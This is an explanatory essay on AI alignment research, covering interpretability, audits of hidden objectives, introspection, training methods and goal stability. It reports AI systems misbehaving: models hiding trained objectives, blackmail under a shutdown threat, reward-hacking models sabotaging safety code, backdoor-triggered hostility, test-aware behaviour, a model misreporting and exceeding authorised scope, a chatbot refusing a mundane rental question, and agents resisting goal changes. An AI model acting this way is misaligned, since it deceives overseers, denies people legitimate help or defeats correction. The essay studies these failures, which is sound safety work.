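A simple linear probe got 39% of squares right in mazes of 11 by 11 squares. A small neural network got 76%, so the model seems to hold the information in a more complicated form. The probe rarely missed the goal, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal, which blurred the maps. Its best single guess was less than two steps from the true position on average, even in the largest mazes. The maps' accuracy fell from about 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

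The blurry maps help explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since an inaccurate map will make some bad moves look good. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded one. Still, the result suggests that the model sometimes went the wrong way because it represented the maze inaccurately, rather than because it had stopped pursuing the goal.

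Another decoder tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 42% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66% from those after it, compared with 25% for guessing. From the earlier activations, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the activations contain some information about a plan, and reasoning seems to shift them towards the next step.

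The researchers then replaced activations with ones from a maze in which the agent or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the maze or at the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the tokens describing the maze is similar to showing the model another maze.

The study's probes found the model's estimate of where the goal square was and traces of a plan to reach it. The prompt had supplied the goal, and a model told to avoid that square would also need to represent its position, so the probes found a correlate of the goal. Nobody has yet identified the part of the model that makes it head towards the square.

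### Traits and hidden objectives

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. They prompted a model to show a trait, prompted it to avoid the trait, and took the difference between its average activations in the two cases. Adding this direction to the model's activations made it show the trait more strongly. They could also use the direction to detect changes in a model's character during further training.

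This meets the requirement that changing the feature changes behaviour, but the feature corresponds to a trait rather than an outcome the assistant is pursuing. An assistant may flatter people because it wants their approval, because it wants a high rating, or out of habit. Reducing sycophancy could be very useful without showing which of these is true.

An audit by Anthropic in 2025 came closer to looking for a goal. Researchers trained a model to believe that the reward models used in training have certain biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams that didn't know the objective then tried to discover it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025)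 adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

The successful teams identified an objective that explains many odd habits at once. But an auditor who works it out partly from the training data may learn where the objective came from without learning how the network stores it. And if a goal developed as a side effect of ordinary training, developers might have no suspicious documents to find.

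Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B so that they could compare auditing methods on more than one model. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught the behaviour with either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, then used one of two kinds of further training to stop the model confessing.

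An AI investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
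| Conversation, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that used the models' internals helped mainly with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. There, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they made the investigator slightly worse.

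One reason is that evidence helps only if the investigator understands it. A feature dictionary picked out programming-test formats in a model that cheated by writing the expected answers into its code, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

Most of the 14 behaviours are traits or habits, although one model was supposed to want users to become emotionally attached to it. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, so goals that emerge more gradually could be harder to find. The benchmark mostly measures how often an investigator can correctly describe what a model does, which may not establish why the model does it.

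### The words a model is disposed to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to read activations as lists of words. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words a given pattern of activity makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change would affect the final layer at the same token and all later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens gives each word in the vocabulary a score:

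scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

Here *h* is the activations at that layer, *J* is the average effect on the final layer, and *W* turns the final layer's activations into a score for each word.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the lens picked out "spider", although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in each of two larger models.

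The researchers compare the words on these lists to a global workspace. In the neuroscience theory of that name, the brain makes a small selection of its information widely available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays out of reach. In another test, they used examples to find the model's representation of an intermediate idea, then split it into the part the lens can express and the rest. The lens part usually made up only 10% to 15% of the representation, but swapping it changed the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. A probe may therefore pick up mostly activity that matters little to the reasoning.

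*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a response by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory. They call the finding a landmark but point out differences from the brain, including the models' lack of a body and of a lasting memory of past events. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, contributes a partial replication on an open-weight model.

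Some of the experiments bear more directly on motives. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job in which it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. As the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words about tests and fiction, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. Changing how the model interpreted its situation exposed a disposition that its ordinary behaviour had hidden. In most runs the model still refused, reasoning that blackmail is wrong.

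The researchers also returned to the model from the 2025 audit. Even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-scoring words at the start of its answer. Neither word was among the top 25 in a version without the hidden objective. This is a striking clue, but the researchers knew which words to look for, and in this experiment they only read the model's activity. To show that they had found the objective itself, they would have to change that activity and see whether the model stopped putting chocolate in its recipes.

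Results from a model that cheated on programming tasks give a reason for caution. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared as it began its answers to ordinary coding requests. These words were already common after the model had read documents about cheating, but before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat. They may indicate an intention, or they may partly reflect how much the model had just read about cheating.

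The strongest causal evidence comes from an experiment with Haiku 4.5. Researchers trained the model to write reflections on ethical principles when interrupted during a task and asked for them. Nobody asked for reflections in later tests, but the model's average dishonesty score in reports about invented software bugs still fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. On a separate test of deception, removing directions for such words reversed only part of the improvement. These directions made the model more honest in situations where the researchers hadn't directly trained its behaviour. They look more like a character trait, or a habit of considering certain things, than an outcome the model pursues.

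The lens also misses a good deal. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Sonnet 4.5's workspace while it was answering questions about a Spanish passage. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers warn that a well-practised harmful habit might bypass the workspace in the same way.

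A list of words doesn't show how they fit together either. "Plants", "healthy" and "camera" could appear in both greenhouse controllers, even though one watches the camera to keep the plants healthy and the other uses the plants to get a good reading from the camera.

### What can a model report about itself?

Asking an agent about its goals takes much less effort than examining its internals, and it sometimes works. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, many readily described their hidden behaviours when asked. A modest amount of training made confessions much rarer while leaving the behaviours in place, so a denial is weak evidence, though a confession may be informative.

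People can give confident explanations for choices they never made, so researchers want to know whether a model's reports depend on what is happening inside it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests from 2025 in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the direction for a concept to a model's activations, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes answered correctly before the concept had affected its text, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading what it had written. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts the success rate for Opus 4 and 4.1 at about 20%, with almost no false alarms.

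Others have found similar effects in models that anyone can download, but the results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document about introspection helped a Qwen model detect injected concepts but reduced a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Training can greatly improve performance. One trained model detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts.

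*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that such training may install a new mechanism for the task instead of revealing an ability the model already had. It also asks whether a model that detects something is representing its own state or only reacting to something unusual and reporting that. Lederman and Mahowald make the related criticism that models can notice an anomaly without being able to tell what it is, and often guess a common concept.

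In their workspace experiments, Gurnee and colleagues found that a model could report an injected concept when they used the part of its representation that the lens can express, but rarely when they used the rest. Attention heads carry information between tokens, and disabling 1% of them in the relevant layers reduced the rate of successful reports from 54% to 9%. Some reports therefore depend on particular internal activity, but a model's ability to report an inserted concept such as "lightning" is far from enough to show that it can accurately report its own goals.

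The model may also have reactions that it doesn't report. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its answer for it with the option it had rejected. The lens showed a strong "BUT" at that point, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. Someone who read only those answers would have been wrong about which outcome the model had said it preferred.

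Models that write out their reasoning give people more to read, but OpenAI said in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model's chain of thought had become harder to monitor.

### Training an honest reporter

Perhaps developers could build a separate system that reads an AI's internals and reports truthfully on what it finds. Benson-Tilsen explored this idea in 2023 through a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a critic.

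The optimist plans to make an AI honest, ask it what each of its plans would lead to, and reject the bad ones. The critic answers that if the AI isn't aiming at anything people want, every powerful plan it makes may have bad effects. Rejecting them all would leave an AI that is safe only because it does nothing significant. The optimist then suggests asking the AI what it is trying to do, so that developers can correct its aim. To get honest answers, developers would train a reporter to find where the AI stores each piece of information.

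The critic points out that this training works only where people can check the answers. If an AI is finding its way to cheese in a maze, developers know where the cheese is and can correct a reporter that gets it wrong. Arghal and colleagues trained their maze probes this way. But nobody can check a reporter's answers about what a powerful AI wants, or about ideas that no human has had, and a reporter that passes every maze test could still get those answers wrong.

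The optimist thinks honesty may be simple enough for a reporter to learn from easy cases and apply to hard ones. The critic replies that a reporter needs a lot of general intelligence to follow a powerful mind and explain it to people, so getting the reporter to aim at honesty would bring back much of the original problem.

The optimist's best reply is that the reporter can be much weaker than the AI, because it can copy the AI's ideas from its internals instead of coming up with them, and the AI would find it hard to think in secret. This is plausible for some kinds of information. The Jacobian lens is far simpler than the models it reads, and it needs no labeled examples to detect "spider". But it can only output words that people already use, and its basic version outputs one token at a time, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries.

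The critic doubts that copying is enough, and gives the example of a chess beginner who has never heard of a pawn chain. A reporter could truthfully list which pieces attack and defend which in a grandmaster's plan, but the beginner would understand the plan only after learning the concept from the list. People might not be able to learn a more alien concept this way, and it isn't clear what an honest report of it would be.

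Developers could also make the AI harder to read by acting on the reports. Suppose they delete everything the reporter identifies as knowledge of how to manipulate people. If that knowledge is useful to the AI, the AI may develop a substitute that the reporter doesn't recognise.

Benson-Tilsen thinks the plan loses what made honesty attractive. When an honest person tells you their plans, the same mind plans and speaks, using the same beliefs for both. A separate reporter isn't the mind that plans, so the AI can act on something that never reaches the report. Developers could reduce the pressure on the AI to become unreadable by using the reporter only to decide whether to trust the AI, not to train or edit it. They would then need another way to correct any problems the reporter found.

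## Can training produce good intentions without a theory of the mind being trained?

Developers can correct the problems they find in a model by training it further. They may not know what the extra training does to the model's goals, but they can test whether it now behaves better. People bred good sheepdogs for centuries before anyone knew about genes, and many AI developers hope to succeed in the same way.

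People who think it can argue that a language model has read so much human writing that it already represents what people mean by words like "honest" and "steal", so nobody has to define them. In their view, developers can write down how they want the model to behave and train it to do so. Where it goes wrong, they can find the fault by experiment and correct it.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, disagreed about this question in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving expected something to change once models passed human ability, because none of the training data would come from above that level.

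### Four steps to safe motives

Carlsmith sets out the hopeful case most carefully, in a September 2025 talk based on his essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*. He divides the situations an AI might face into safe and dangerous ones. In a dangerous situation, the AI has an option with a real chance of permanently taking control from humanity. Developers can test and retrain an AI in safe situations as often as they like. But nobody will be able to retrain it if it seizes power, so its good behaviour has to carry over to dangerous situations the first time.

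His plan has four steps. Developers first get the AI to follow instructions in a common-sense way in all the safe situations they can test. They then make sure it isn't behaving well only to pass the tests. Next, they learn enough about how AIs generalise to be justifiably confident that this one will also follow instructions in dangerous situations. Finally, they give it instructions that rule out seizing power.

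Carlsmith thinks the last step is probably the easiest. A model's knowledge of human language helps most there, since "Do not take over the world" isn't a subtle instruction. He expects the hardest problem to be an AI that fakes good behaviour, which engineers don't face even with technologies that may be hard to make safe, such as nuclear plants. He is least sure how to approach the third step, because even an AI that isn't deceiving anyone may generalise badly. For example, an AI that refused to steal in every test may have objected only to breaking locks, and so may be willing to steal when it can open an electronic lock instead.

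Carlsmith expects much of the evidence to come from behaviour. You can be confident, without scanning his brain, that a friend won't shoot you the first time you hand him a gun. He grants that your own experience of being human may help, as may your friend's wish to stay out of prison. But developers can study an AI far more intensively than psychologists can study a person. They could test it in a vast number of situations, change its training, and repeat the tests to see what changed.

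Carlsmith hopes this would lead to a predictive theory of AI psychology, with help from tools that examine a model's internals. His plan therefore needs a theory of how training changes behaviour, which people could build by experiment without first settling what a goal is. Benson-Tilsen objects that regularities found this way tend to fail when a mind is put to a new kind of use, which is when Carlsmith needs them to hold.

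### How companies write intentions down

Anthropic calls its account of how Claude should behave a constitution, and OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec. According to Irving, Anthropic mostly describes a good character and explains its reasons, with a few hard rules. OpenAI uses many more rules, puts less effort into giving the model a unified personality, and wants it to defer more to people.

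The Model Spec also ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. If a garden centre builds an assistant on an OpenAI model and tells it to discuss only gardening, a customer can't override that instruction by asking for help with a tax return. The garden centre, in turn, can't override OpenAI's rules by telling the assistant to explain how to poison someone.

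The greenhouse owner could give her controller a rule against dyeing leaves, or she could explain that she needs to know how her plants are really doing, so it mustn't make them look healthier than they are. The explanation also covers hanging a photograph in front of the lens, which the rule doesn't mention. But the explanation leaves more to the controller's judgement, and is harder to check compliance with than the rule.

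To change a model, developers have to turn their written principles into training. In a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model writes two answers to a prompt, and a model given the principles judges which answer fits them better. These judgements replace human ones in training the reward model. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in 2024, developers train the model on reasoning that refers to the relevant rules, until it can recall and apply them when they aren't in its prompt.

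### Do principles carry over to new situations?

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research used a training method called deliberative alignment to teach models a short set of principles against covert action, such as withholding or distorting information. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards.

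That is a very large drop, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they suspected a test, and they behaved better when they suspected one. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when they think nobody is testing them. A before-and-after comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the principles from that of the extra training. To separate them, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model on the same situations, one with the principles and one with only the approved actions.

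Anthropic's experiment with ethical reflections, described earlier, is better in one respect, because Claude Haiku 4.5 became more honest in its bug reports without any examples of honest ones to copy. A model can evidently learn from principles to behave in ways nobody has demonstrated to it. This isn't yet a reason to prefer principles to examples, because training on examples can also change behavior that the examples don't show, sometimes for the worse.

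### Lessons that spread too little or too far

Early agents often learned too narrow a lesson, or the wrong one, as the CoinRun agent did when it ignored the coin. Irving gave 80,000 Hours a later example from Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. Sparrow mainly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions inoffensively but readily wrote horribly racist poems.

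Irving's interviewer suggested that a much more capable model would surely apply a rule against racism to poems. Irving accepted that models probably generalise better as they improve. But he had recently asked Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, a mundane question about his rental contract, and it had refused to answer, as if he were planning a cyberattack. He thinks developers rely on generalisation more than they should.

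In larger models, training on a narrow task can also change behavior on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant put security holes into programs without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AIs should enslave people, about 20% of the time. The original model almost never did this. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

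They also trained a version to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. It gave the hostile answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about it would have found nothing wrong.

Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that cheating can have a similar effect. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, and it learned to use them during reinforcement learning. The model then became more deceptive in other settings. When it worked on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. When the training prompts said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

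The persona account holds that training selects what sort of character the assistant is, which would explain both results. It also implies that training a model to behave well in one area should improve its behaviour in others, and there is some evidence for this. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few hundred examples of harmless behaviour were enough to reverse emergent misalignment in a model.

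Both sides can use these results. Researchers found remedies within months, without a theory of minds. But Betley and colleagues discovered the problem by accident, and researchers needed further experiments to learn that one sentence in a prompt could determine whether training produced a hostile or harmless model.

### Can AI researchers fix the failures themselves?

AI agents can now run many time-consuming experiments. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that used further training to reduce sycophancy, political bias and other failures in language models, with very little human help. In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures, including deception, power seeking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, they picked an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights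 that had plenty of room to improve.

Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, checked the score and tried again. A monitor rejected methods that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model.

The score for each test was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect performance that the training had closed:

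gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 60% honest answers to 90% would have closed 75% of its gap (0.3 / 0.4). The researchers combined the three to five tests for each failure with a geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of the product. A method scores 0.6 if it closes 60% of the gap on each of three tests. A method that closes 90% on two tests and nothing on the third has the same ordinary average but scores 0. This stopped the agents from winning by fixing only the easy part of a problem.

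For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also nearly always helped in Petri, a tool in which another AI invents conversations to provoke the bad behaviour. When agents optimised for only one test instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over.

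The agents also did better than people. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figures are the best of about 150 attempts. A more telling result is that agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea.

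The improvements may have come with a decline in the models' ability to follow exact instructions. Their scores on this fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the researchers' check, but it used only 200 prompts and couldn't reliably detect a fall smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A real decline would be a problem for Carlsmith's plan, which begins with following instructions, though the test covers only simple requirements that a program can verify.

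A further experiment came closer to what developers would need in practice, which is a model that helps align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Sonnet could write training data but not invent new training methods, and the researchers rejected any data that made one of the ten failures significantly worse. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had produced about 2,400 examples that brought the model's alignment score in Petri to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

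The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by retraining the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of the winning methods came from cheating, but these agents weren't trying very hard to escape detection.

This is good evidence that developers can correct known failures in present models without understanding how the model stores its goals. It is weaker evidence about the goals themselves, because the tests measure conduct, and a model that is honest only when someone might check could get the same score. Unseen tests and invented conversations make that explanation less plausible but don't rule it out. The study didn't check whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the agents can't work on a failure that nobody has thought to test for.

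### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in particular better at staying within its authorised scope. The company had improved several stages of training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them first.

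According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved in another way: it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. Training that rewards persistence could plausibly produce both changes, since an agent can treat a refusal of permission as one more obstacle. This is a guess, and OpenAI still plans to investigate what caused the regression.

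The tests worked and OpenAI didn't release the model, which gives some support to learning by experiment. However, the company had just reported progress on this problem, and the next version did worse on it for reasons OpenAI didn't yet know. Tests can also miss problems. Anthropic says its audits before release failed to warn of serious misalignment in its models. But it also says that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning made the models less likely to explain away inconvenient evidence.

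### Beyond what people can judge

All this evidence comes from models whose work people can still mostly check. Irving says companies plan to handle stronger models partly by having models help supervise their own training. If developers already had a perfectly good superintelligence, it could supervise the training of every earlier model, and the process might go well. But they have to start with the weaker models, and nobody knows whether a slightly flawed supervisor will make its successor better or worse.

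One proposal is to have two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that the honest side will usually win. Beth Barnes tested this at OpenAI with human debaters and physics problems. She fixed several flaws in the rules, but one remained. A dishonest debater could make a long, complicated argument with a mistake neither side could find. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the judge had no reason to believe that. Irving says this problem still has no good solution. Training that bases rewards on such debates could therefore reinforce persuasive mistakes.

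The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued, as Irving's interviewer recalled, that training won't teach models to try to take over the world, because developers will mostly train them on tasks that last a month at most and nobody can take over the world in a month. Irving thinks this confuses the length of a plan with the length of its parts. A model could draw up a plan for several years in a week and then carry it out as a series of week-long tasks, all of which its training would have made it good at. Short training tasks therefore don't guarantee that a model will be unable to carry out such a plan, though this doesn't show that it would want to.

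### When should the training stop?

Continuing to train on a flawed reward is dangerous, and so is stopping. Byrnes compares the problem to steering a boat by a radio beacon on jagged rocks. The boat will hit the rocks if you keep steering towards the beacon, but it will drift if you stop.

Byrnes's brain-like AI uses one learning process to improve its model of the world and another to adjust its desires, so that plans that earn more reward become more attractive. If the second process runs for too long, it also fits the desires to errors in the reward, which Byrnes calls over-sculpting. Stopping the process early, or under-sculpting, leaves the AI with desires that nobody is correcting.

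Suppose a greenhouse controller learns its desires in this way. At first the owner inspects the plants by hand, so watering comes to have a value of 9 for the controller and dyeing the leaves a value of 2. She then goes away and leaves the camera's count to set the reward. Watering still earns 9 on average, but dyeing now earns 10. The controller usually waters, but occasionally tries something else, and each time it uses the dye, the value of dyeing moves a fifth of the way towards the reward:

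new value = old value + 0.2 × (10 − old value)

After one use of the dye, its value is 3.6. After nine uses it is 8.93, still less than the value of watering. After ten it is 9.14, and from then on the controller will choose dye whenever it can.

The programmers could prevent this by freezing the controller's desires when the owner leaves. It would keep watering, because it likes thriving plants. But it would also keep learning about the world, and eventually it would find a spray that keeps plants alive and green but permanently stops them growing. Until then, "thriving" had meant alive, green, growing and in flower, all at once. A sprayed plant would be only alive and green.

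A human gardener would think about the sprayed plants, notice how she felt about them, and perhaps decide that a plant that never grows is sad. The controller has no such feelings. Byrnes thinks its behavior would depend on details of its code. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. Or it might replace its old idea of thriving with new concepts that it had no desires about. If the programmers unfroze its desires so that it could learn about the spray, it would learn from the camera that green plants are good, and the dye would soon become attractive again.

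Stopping training at the right moment isn't a reliable solution either. It depends on the AI learning the simple, intended idea before it learns the flaws in the reward, and Byrnes doubts that this will happen. "Don't mislead people" is no simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", and he expects an AI to learn the second one first, because people show their annoyance when they catch it, so stopping early would preserve the wrong desire.

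It may help to allow learning only in some situations. Byrnes suspects that human compassion works partly like this, with people learning what others feel from those who are physically present and not unlearning it when nobody is there. The programmers could let the controller's desires change only when the owner was inspecting the plants herself. That would protect those desires from the camera, but not from her mistakes or from situations she never inspected. Byrnes offers no general solution.

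Critics reply that Claude already makes sensible moral judgements about strange situations, without any innate human feelings. Byrnes agrees that today's language models are basically fine, but thinks this is mainly because they imitate human writing, which includes plenty of people's reactions to science fiction. He expects reinforcement learning to shape AIs more over time, and imitation less. If he is right, the good behaviour of present models will be a poor guide to how later models behave.

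### A predictor with no goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award and founded the research organisation LawZero, thinks developers should avoid training goals into the system. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in April 2026, he described what he calls Scientist AI. He would use mostly the same data and techniques as for a language model, but train the system to give the probability that a statement is true. Like a weather forecast, it would have no preference about what happens.

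Such a predictor could make other AIs safer. Before an untrusted agent acted, the predictor would estimate the probability that the action would cause various kinds of harm, and the system would block the action if that probability was too high. Bengio also wants to turn the predictor into an agent. The predictor would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and a program would choose actions based on those estimates.

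He says he can state mathematical conditions on the training under which hidden goals are extremely unlikely to lead the predictor to do harm, and he believes the same kind of guarantee can cover the agent. At the time of the interview he hadn't yet published the mathematics. It is also not yet known whether a real training run can meet the conditions. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a frontier model would cost billions.

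Even if all this works, somebody has to specify the goals. Suppose the greenhouse has a fungus and the owner asks for at least nine healthy plants, with the safety goal that no visitor gets ill. The predictor considers two treatments, and for simplicity the two goals are independent:

| Action | Achieves the user's goal | Achieves the safety goal | Achieves both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray a strong fungicide | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.882 |
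| Prune and water | 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.799 |

If the agent picks the action most likely to achieve both goals, it will spray, despite a 10% chance of making somebody ill, because it treats a sick visitor as no worse than a failed crop. If the system first blocks every action with more than a 1% chance of harm, the agent will prune and water instead. The predictor can supply the probabilities, but it can't determine whether the limit should be 1%, because it has no preferences.

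The wording matters as much as the limit. If the owner had asked for a camera reading of ten green plants, the predictor would truthfully report that dye was the best way to get it. If the safety goal mentioned only visitors, the agent would ignore the neighbour's bees. The owner could ask the predictor about bees only if she thought of them. She could also ask how likely an action was to cause any harm that people would object to. To answer, the predictor would need to have learned what people mean by harm, including in cases no human had judged. The critic in Benson-Tilsen's dialogue expected an honest reporter to fail in such cases.

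Bengio says his guarantee doesn't cover misuse, such as somebody removing the safety goal or telling the agent to preserve itself. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power may be more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent the accident.

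## Can a specified goal survive learning, and can mistakes in it be corrected?

Even if an agent starts with the right goal, it will go on learning, and it may rewrite parts of itself or build other agents to work for it. If it starts with the wrong goal, people will want to change it. Planning for both cases is hard because whatever preserves a good goal may also preserve a bad one.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

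In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Suppose, for example, that someone offers to change the greenhouse controller's goal from healthy plants to the camera's count. The controller has to judge this offer by its current goal. If it keeps that goal, it will water the plants and can expect 9 healthy ones. If it accepts the new goal, it will dye the leaves, leaving 2 healthy plants. So it declines, even though the change would look excellent by the new goal. Similarly, the chess robot in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

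The controller would still accept a good enough offer. If the person making the offer would also revive 20 ailing plants next door, and the controller's utility function counted those too, accepting would be better because it would result in 22 healthy plants instead of 9. *Rational agents have universal drives* gives the example of a very poor system that accepts payment for adopting a marketer's goals.

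The argument assumes that the agent has a settled goal to protect. In a talk about the same ideas, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro expected self-improving systems to start by clarifying their goals. A robot that wants to play both chess and checkers has to decide how to weigh one against the other. Until then, it has no complete utility function to defend.

The argument also depends on the agent continuing to judge changes reliably. In an online discussion of corrigibility, someone imagined an AI that wants to make money. It decides it would earn more if it enjoyed its work for its own sake, so it changes itself and ends up working constantly for no pay. It judged the change by its old goal, but lost that goal because it predicted the result badly. Even an agent that predicts well can keep its goal only if "healthy plants" keeps the same meaning, and an ontological crisis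 could change that meaning.

A goal is reflectively stable if it survives the mind's own learning and self-revision. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) note that problems with reflective stability weren't obvious in the language models of the time, so people disagreed about whether anyone had to solve them before handing intellectual work over to AIs. They suggest that such problems could appear in later models if those models reconsider their priorities while working and have unstable preferences.

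### Does any part of a mind stay the same?

Benson-Tilsen thinks AI alignment researchers have never properly understood why reflective stability matters. He argues that a highly capable mind must have a source of knowledge, and that this source involves deep change. When there is a lot of deep change, many strong efforts to achieve goals are acting on every part of the mind. No property, data format or way of thinking will then last unless something makes it last. Since most things can't survive in those conditions, anyone who wants a safeguard to survive has to know what sort of thing can.

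For example, suppose the owner has added a rule against dye to the controller's planning program, and the controller later rewrites that program to run faster. The controller may not be trying to remove the rule, but the rule will stop working if the new program describes its plans in a form the rule can't process. It will stay broken unless something in the controller leads it to repair the rule.

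Benson-Tilsen considered an apparent counterexample, a reasoner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, as the controller did with its two hypotheses about wilted plants. Its beliefs change constantly, but its method of updating them seems to stay the same, even if the reasoner can revise itself. He replied that this kind of change isn't deep, because each observation only adjusts hypotheses the reasoner already has. Deep change affects the parts a designer would have considered fundamental. The program might come to do its real thinking elsewhere, so that the list labelled "hypotheses" no longer held the ones it was actually considering. If the controller built itself a detailed simulator of plants, that list might contain only the entry "the simulator is right".

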